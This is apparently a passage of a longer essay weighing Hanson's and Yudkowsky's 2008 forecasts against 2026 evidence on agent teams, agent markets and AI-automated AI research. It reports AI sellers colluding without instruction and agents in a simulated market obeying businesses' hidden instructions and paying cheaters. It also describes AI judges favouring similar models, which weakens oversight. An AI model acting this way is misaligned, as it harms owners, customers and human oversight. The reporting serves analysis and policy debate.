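In September 2026 Anthropic published a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about whole numbers that mathematicians had tried to prove for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles succeeded in the 1990s. The formal proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean accepted it. Anthropic reports that a team of agents finished the work in a little under two weeks and wrote about six billion tokens.

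The agents shared a platform called Prove2Me, which kept a tree of all the statements they had to prove and showed how those statements depended on each other. An agent could search the tree for a result that another had already proved. Columbia DAPLab (2026), a university laboratory, says that a proof this large and interconnected is too much for any single agent. Early attempts without the platform failed because agents lost track of their work and repeated what others had done.

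On 9 November Anthropic described a second attempt, in which a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the formal proof using general tools and a shared database (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). One agent led the other 999, with no human in charge. They took 30 hours, compared with 11 days for the first attempt (Imperatrice, 2026, *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème*). That is almost nine times as fast, but the first team had only dozens of agents. Speed therefore seems to have risen by less than the number of agents, even though the second team also had a newer, better model.

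A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would need almost two years to write six billion, so in practice the team did something that one agent could not. But every agent in the second team ran on the same model, and none had a kind of mathematical skill that the others lacked. The team added speed, a shared record and a way to avoid repeating work. A fair comparison would give one agent the same platform and two years to use it, but nobody has reported doing this.

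The task was also unusually suitable for a team. Wiles had already found the argument, the agents could divide it into thousands of smaller statements, and Lean could reject any mistake immediately. Few jobs in business or government have all three advantages. For example, no program can check a company's strategy and identify which paragraph is wrong.

Anthropic's search for company directors similarly passes the first half of the test, because the work was broad and one agent was too slow. Neither case passes the second half, and no published experiment has shown a network that is general when its best member is not. The leading models have also become more general since Tomašev and colleagues wrote their paper, which leaves fewer gaps for other agents to fill. If this continues, a single model might meet their definition of AGI before any patchwork does, and networks would then mainly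 scale up an ability that one model already had.

### Dealing with strangers' agents

An economy also requires agents to deal with others that have different goals. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers published Magentic Marketplace, an experiment in which 100 agents acted for customers and 300 for businesses in a simulated market. To find a restaurant that served particular dishes, for example, a customer's agent searched the market, contacted some businesses, compared their offers and paid one.

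The best models came close to the ideal result for their customers when the search tool showed them only the most suitable businesses, but did much worse when they had to find good options themselves. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, and a business gained 10 to 30 times as much advantage from answering quickly as from offering better quality. In a real market with such customers, businesses would have reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better quality.

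The researchers also let some businesses cheat by making false claims or giving hidden instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attacks, but under the worst of them GPT-4o and two small open-weight models sent all their payments to the cheating businesses. The experiment used 2025 models and no real money, and the same researchers ran every agent. It is still good evidence that an agent that otherwise works well for its owner can fail badly when another agent tries to exploit it.

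Agents may also collude, and without rules to prevent this, a market with many agents might behave like a single seller. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which language models acted as competing sellers, each instructed to make money for its owner. The models divided up the products between them or reduced competition, although nobody had told them to collude. Examining one agent at a time would not reveal the problem, because it arises only when several agents interact. The paper therefore proposes public rules for agent markets, with monitoring, rewards and penalties.

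Tomašev and colleagues recommend similar precautions. They would require every agent to have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner and to deposit money that it would lose if it cheated. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading when activity rose suspiciously fast. They also want to separate agent markets from the open internet and the financial system, although they admit that these markets are valuable only because agents can affect the outside world. Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, and the customers in Microsoft's experiment would have been less likely to buy from an honest business because of the delay.

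Agents already carry out some real trade between different owners. The American health insurer Curative has an agent that negotiates more than 2,000 contracts a week with healthcare providers, according to Anthropic, which supplies the model. These contracts bind separate organisations with opposing interests, whether a person or another agent negotiates for the provider, so they are better evidence of an economy than a thousand agents working on one proof.

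Consumers have begun to use agents too. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to *Fortune*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its competing agent, Muse, in six weeks. These agents spend their users' money, but shops can sell to them without using agents, so a large number of Muse accounts doesn't mean that there is a large market in which agents trade with each other.

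The best-known place where agents owned by strangers interact is Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026, where agents post and reply to one another while people watch. Ruan cites a count of more than 770,000 registered agents, of which about 90,700, or 12%, were active in the first three weeks. By early February, 1.5 million agents had registered, but the security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 people owned them, an average of 88 agents each. Meta bought the forum in March.

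The economist David Holtz studied Moltbook's first days and found very little conversation. More than 93% of comments received no reply, and about a third of all messages were exact copies of a few popular texts. People could also tell their agents what to write, or pose as agents themselves. A very large number of agents gathered on Moltbook within a week, but it provides almost no evidence that they formed a society or an economy.

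### A few models underneath

A market can contain thousands of differently named agents that all depend on the same few base models. In December 2025, Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, for a total of 88%. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage shares. These three shares alone give 2,770, and American competition authorities consider any market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

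Measuring by spending overstates the share of expensive models. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models from many companies. Its customers are more likely than most to experiment, so the open-weight share across all businesses was probably between the two estimates. Both figures are now a year old, and they cover all uses of language models because nobody publishes reliable shares for agents alone.

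Open-weight models make ownership less concentrated without making the agents much more varied. If a thousand companies download the same model, no supplier can switch it off or raise its price, but their agents all start with the same knowledge and weaknesses. A hidden instruction that fools one agent can probably fool many of the others.

Even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-choice question would agree a third of the time. Models that shared a developer or a design made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when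 they shared neither.

Asking several agents for a second opinion is less useful when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents are each wrong 20% of the time and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the customer has paid three times as much for no gain in accuracy. Real models are somewhere in between.

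Running many agents on the same few base models also makes it harder for one AI to supervise another. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved, and that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. A lead agent that checks its own copies may therefore approve errors it would have made itself. Tomašev and colleagues want to protect agent markets with several layers of safeguards that mostly fail for different reasons. If the traders, monitors and judges all run on two or three base models, one flaw could get through every layer.

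## AI research done by AI inside the companies

In his first post of 2008, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that would use its own tools to build better ones and keep the best for itself. Companies that train leading models now do something similar. Their models write code and run experiments for later models, often months before being released to customers. Drexler forecast that AI would automate AI development one task at a time. Yudkowsky forecast that an AI able to do this work would leave everyone else behind. His forecast also requires the gains to stay with whoever makes them.

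### How much of the work Claude does

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In October, Infobae reported, citing the company's securities filing, that Claude had written over 90% of code contributions in September.

The amount of code has grown even faster. By Anthropic's count, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The filing's figure for the third quarter was over 45 times. If the two measures are comparable, code per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter, far more than anyone thinks the research sped up. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and they don't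 show who decided what to write.

In September Anthropic tried to measure the research more directly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee it, and where the computing power goes. IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured AI's share of the research. Staff took about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then graded the results on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise.

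By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of it reached AL5. The 26% may be too high, because one Claude model graded another's contribution. The rise is harder to dismiss, because a lenient grader would presumably have inflated both months' figures. The work Claude led may also account for much less than a quarter of the progress if people still make the most important decisions.

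In an experiment from April 2026, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

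Choosing a research direction is harder for AI models. Anthropic looked at 129 points where one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked models for a better next step. A Claude judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Mythos Preview, the best model tested, to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other points, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

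### Two years of progress in one

None of this shows that the models are improving faster. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that people produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. But people are bad at judging how much AI raises their output. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its coarse answer options and the way it framed the questions.

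METR then went to see for itself. From August to October 2026, a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks, interviewing some 15 employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the estimates, which rest on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

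| Analysis | Progress since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

On the main estimate, Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The drop to 1.4 does not necessarily mean that other companies sped up less, since METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others. All of these figures come from well-specified tasks, where AI tends to do best.

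METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check the most important evidence. Still, METR took no payment for the work, and the result surprised people who knew the subject well. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

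Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", met when AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress compared with the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August the company did not think its research was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

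### Ten days in one

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the evidence Anthropic removed. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. A model's capability depends on both its algorithms and the computing power used to train it. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
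2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power does not change, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so labour must keep speeding up just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, the figure may be about ten times.

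Cotra compares the speed-up at Anthropic to giving each researcher ten working days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that the company could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people. Yudkowsky distinguished between faster researchers and more researchers in 2008, when he insisted that one faster researcher was worth at least as much as several ordinary ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is consistent with Cotra's comparison, although their reports have the usual weaknesses of informal estimates.

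It is very uncertain how much AI progress speeds up when researchers work faster. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed that a fivefold speed-up of researchers would be enough to double overall progress. Anthropic had claimed that doubling progress would take about ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported, or roughly a 40-fold gain. If METR is right that progress has since doubled, either the staff have become far faster than they think or Anthropic's claim was wrong.

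Anthropic may also have given its experiments more computing power, separate from what it uses to train the finished model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that once AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to give them more computers for experiments. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to L<sup>0.55</sup> × C<sup>0.45</sup>, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power for research. If L and C both double, the pace also doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is less than half, rather than 80%. The extra computers might still be an indirect result of AI, since the company would have had less use for them without it, but the company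 had to get them from somebody else.

### A software-only explosion

If AI did all the research on AI software while the supply of chips stayed the same, progress might or might not keep speeding up, depending on a number called r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research done doubles. Software is twice as efficient if it needs half the computing for the same performance.

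In a simple version of the model, the AIs doing the research run on a fixed set of chips, so their speed is proportional to their software's efficiency. Each doubling of the total research requires twice as much work as the last. If r is 1.2, one doubling makes the software 2<sup>1.2</sup>, or about 2.3, times as efficient. The next doubling involves twice the work, done at 2.3 times the speed, so it takes 13% less time. If r is 0.7, the software becomes only about 1.6 times as efficient, and the next doubling takes 23% longer.

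| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Efficiency gained in ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 times the first | 4,096 times |
| 1.0 | the same | 10 times the first | 1,024 times |
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 30 times the first | 128 times |

When r is 1.2, all the doublings together take at most about 7.7 times as long as the first, however many there are. Physical limits would stop the process before it reached infinity, as with Yudkowsky's researchers who ran on their own chips. The threshold of 1 for r corresponds to the threshold for k in his chain reaction. If the first doubling takes a month, the explosion is over in less than eight months, but if it takes a year, the same r spreads the explosion over almost eight years, which would give rivals and governments far more time to respond.

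Published estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that past improvements in software made a value above 1 plausible. A study by Davidson and Tom Houlden later that year used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4, at which the acceleration would soon die out, to 3.6, which would produce an explosion much faster than the one in the table.

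In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives one reason estimates of r may be too high. Researchers commonly estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. But some inventions help large models much more than small ones, as work on transformers by Gundlach and colleagues suggests, so past measurements include the benefit of using each invention in larger training runs. In a software-only explosion the chips are fixed, so that benefit would mostly disappear.

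Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations one year and a better one with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> the next. Its old methods would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match the second model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3 times. If the company tried the new methods at the old scale, it might find that efficiency had risen only 2.5 times. Davidson considers this correction small and unlikely to prevent an explosion. On a logarithmic scale, however, it removes about a quarter of the measured growth, enough to lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9. This would not matter if r were 3, but it could decide the outcome if r is near the central estimate.

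### Experiments, reviews and chips

Anyone who doubts the explosion can accept every figure about AI-written code and still argue that something else, most likely experiments, will limit progress. In the formula Tadepalli uses, a hundred times as much labour with no extra computing makes progress only about 13 times as fast. In the simple model above, r would then have to exceed about 1.8 for an explosion to occur, because each doubling of labour would raise the research input by only 46%. More efficient software can make up for this if it also lets the same chips run more experiments. It helps less if the value of the best ideas only becomes clear in large training runs.

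*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives evidence for both sides. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed most to the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This supports the view that better software alone could bring large gains. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because a company may need many experiments to find a design that takes little computing power to train.

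People can also be a bottleneck. Anthropic found that Claude was writing so much code that human review held up the work. Staff also had far more ideas for projects than they could pursue. Branwen had described this effect of Amdahl's law, which gives the company a reason to have Claude do the reviews too. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic removed the details of that analysis, so outsiders can't judge how carefully METR tested whether computing power would be a limit.

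Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made a broader version of the argument in 2025. They expected most of AI's economic value to come from ordinary work throughout the economy, and much less from research. Formal research has produced only some of the past growth in productivity, and investment in equipment and experience on the job have been very important too. They also thought that AI research requires so many different abilities that an AI able to do all of it could do most other jobs. If so, the economy would already be changing everywhere before research was fully automated. This is close to Hanson's view, and current business spending on coding agents supports it. However, an AI company whose models are already good at AI research does not need to automate the rest of the economy first.

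In a November 2026 debate described in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that the gap between their numbers was not huge. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. His 20% is far above the estimate of less than 1% that Hanson gave in 2008, though Hanson was judging a narrower event, in which one AI rises suddenly and without warning.

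Patel (2026), who hosted them on his podcast, had just moved in the opposite direction. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, partly because it has advanced so quickly in fields where a computer can check the answers. AI research resembles those fields when the goal is to make a training program run faster. On one such task, Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Choosing which large experiment should get a month on the company's chips is much less like work in those fields.

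Some people who expect an explosion want to delay it by redirecting computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving computing power from capabilities research to customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the explosion by a year. On their estimate, cutting computing power for research would slow the explosion considerably, but even a severe cut would not stop it.

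### What the companies still have to buy

The AI companies have automated part of one industry, software, and depend on other firms for nearly everything physical. CNBC reported that SpaceX's prospectus shows Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, until May 2029 for computing at the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

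Anthropic also relies on outside money, and raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The company says that chip factories, the electricity grid and the connections between chips might hold AI back, although it does not expect progress to stall.

This dependence fits Hanson's argument about self-sufficiency. A lender, for example, can refuse to fund the next data centre. But a software-only explosion is dangerous because it would not need new hardware. If r is well above 1, a company could gain a great deal from the chips it already controls before any supplier could react. If r is below 1, or experiments limit the pace, the company has to keep going back to suppliers and investors who also deal with its rivals.

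### Who keeps the gains

Anthropic behaves a little like UberTool in what it conceals. It removed passages from METR's assessment, describing them as information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It also keeps some of its best models inside the company for a time. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up rose from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times after METR added the latest internal models. Some of the acceleration therefore appeared in the company's own measurements before customers or competitors could see it.

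Secrecy has not yet let any company pull away from its rivals. OpenAI was still level with Anthropic in November, and its staff can use their own models for research just as Anthropic's can. As Kokotajlo had argued, a head start is worth more when every company's research speeds up. But a company would pull away completely only if its AI sped up its research more than its rivals' AI sped up theirs, and if leaks did not close the gap.

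Some leading researchers want the companies to slow down together. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of how well its models predict text, going back to GPT-3.5, and proposed common limits that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor their AI well enough. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's record and wrote that self-improvement without human oversight must not happen. Both companies shared information that Hanson's UberTool would have kept from competitors, but neither has yet bound itself to a limit.

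### The two paths Yudkowsky ruled out

Yudkowsky listed three paths he thought AI could take before he ruled out two others for a single AI in December 2008. In the one he feared most, programmers who only partly understand intelligence build a mind that is less intelligent than they are but much faster, and it improves itself until it surpasses them. In another, programmers who understand intelligence deeply build a mind that can safely change itself, but it progresses more slowly because it has to check each change. The third was smooth progress to the level of an average person, which he admitted would count against his view "to some degree".

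One of the forbidden paths was a self-modifying AI that stalls at the level of a very smart person. Nobody has yet seen an AI improve itself that far. AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go from scratch but never redesigned its own learning method, and language models reached their present level through their developers' work. If AI took over all the research at about the level of a very smart person, an r of 0.7 could produce this stall, because each further gain would take longer than the one before. Yudkowsky expected the slope at that point to be very steep, so he was in effect predicting that r would be well above 1.

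The other path ruled out was for programmers to push an AI smoothly past the level of a very smart person without setting off an intelligence explosion. Something very like this has happened in mathematics. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that very smart people had been unable to prove since 1859. The first version in Lean ran to 17.4 million lines, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. No intelligence explosion had followed by early December.

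Yudkowsky can reasonably reply that mathematics is not AI research. The path he described required a mind that was beyond human level in general and still could not improve itself. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". Claude can therefore be superhuman at proofs and still be worse than Anthropic's best people at deciding how to build its successor. In 2008 Yudkowsky described a single scale from roughly human to very smart to slightly superhuman, but the models of 2026 are at different levels in different subjects.

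The verdict also depends on who is doing the improving. If "the AI" means a trained model, its programmers improved it, since Claude does not rewrite its own settings while it works and people still choose the company's goals. On that reading, Yudkowsky was wrong, at least about mathematics. If "the AI" means Anthropic's whole research operation, with Claude leading a quarter of the work, then it is already partly improving itself. Its pace has roughly doubled, so the path is no longer smooth, and the explosion Yudkowsky predicted may be starting later than he expected. If several companies are doing the improving, and they copy one another, buy the same chips and raise money from the same investors, the feedback is spread more widely, as Hanson expected.

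More automation would help show which reading is right. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation projects far ahead from a few months of data. But if it is roughly right and progress is still only about twice as fast as before, the bottlenecks are real and Yudkowsky's forbidden path will be much harder to explain away. If each doubling comes sooner than the last at one company but not at the others, Hanson's position will be the harder one to defend.
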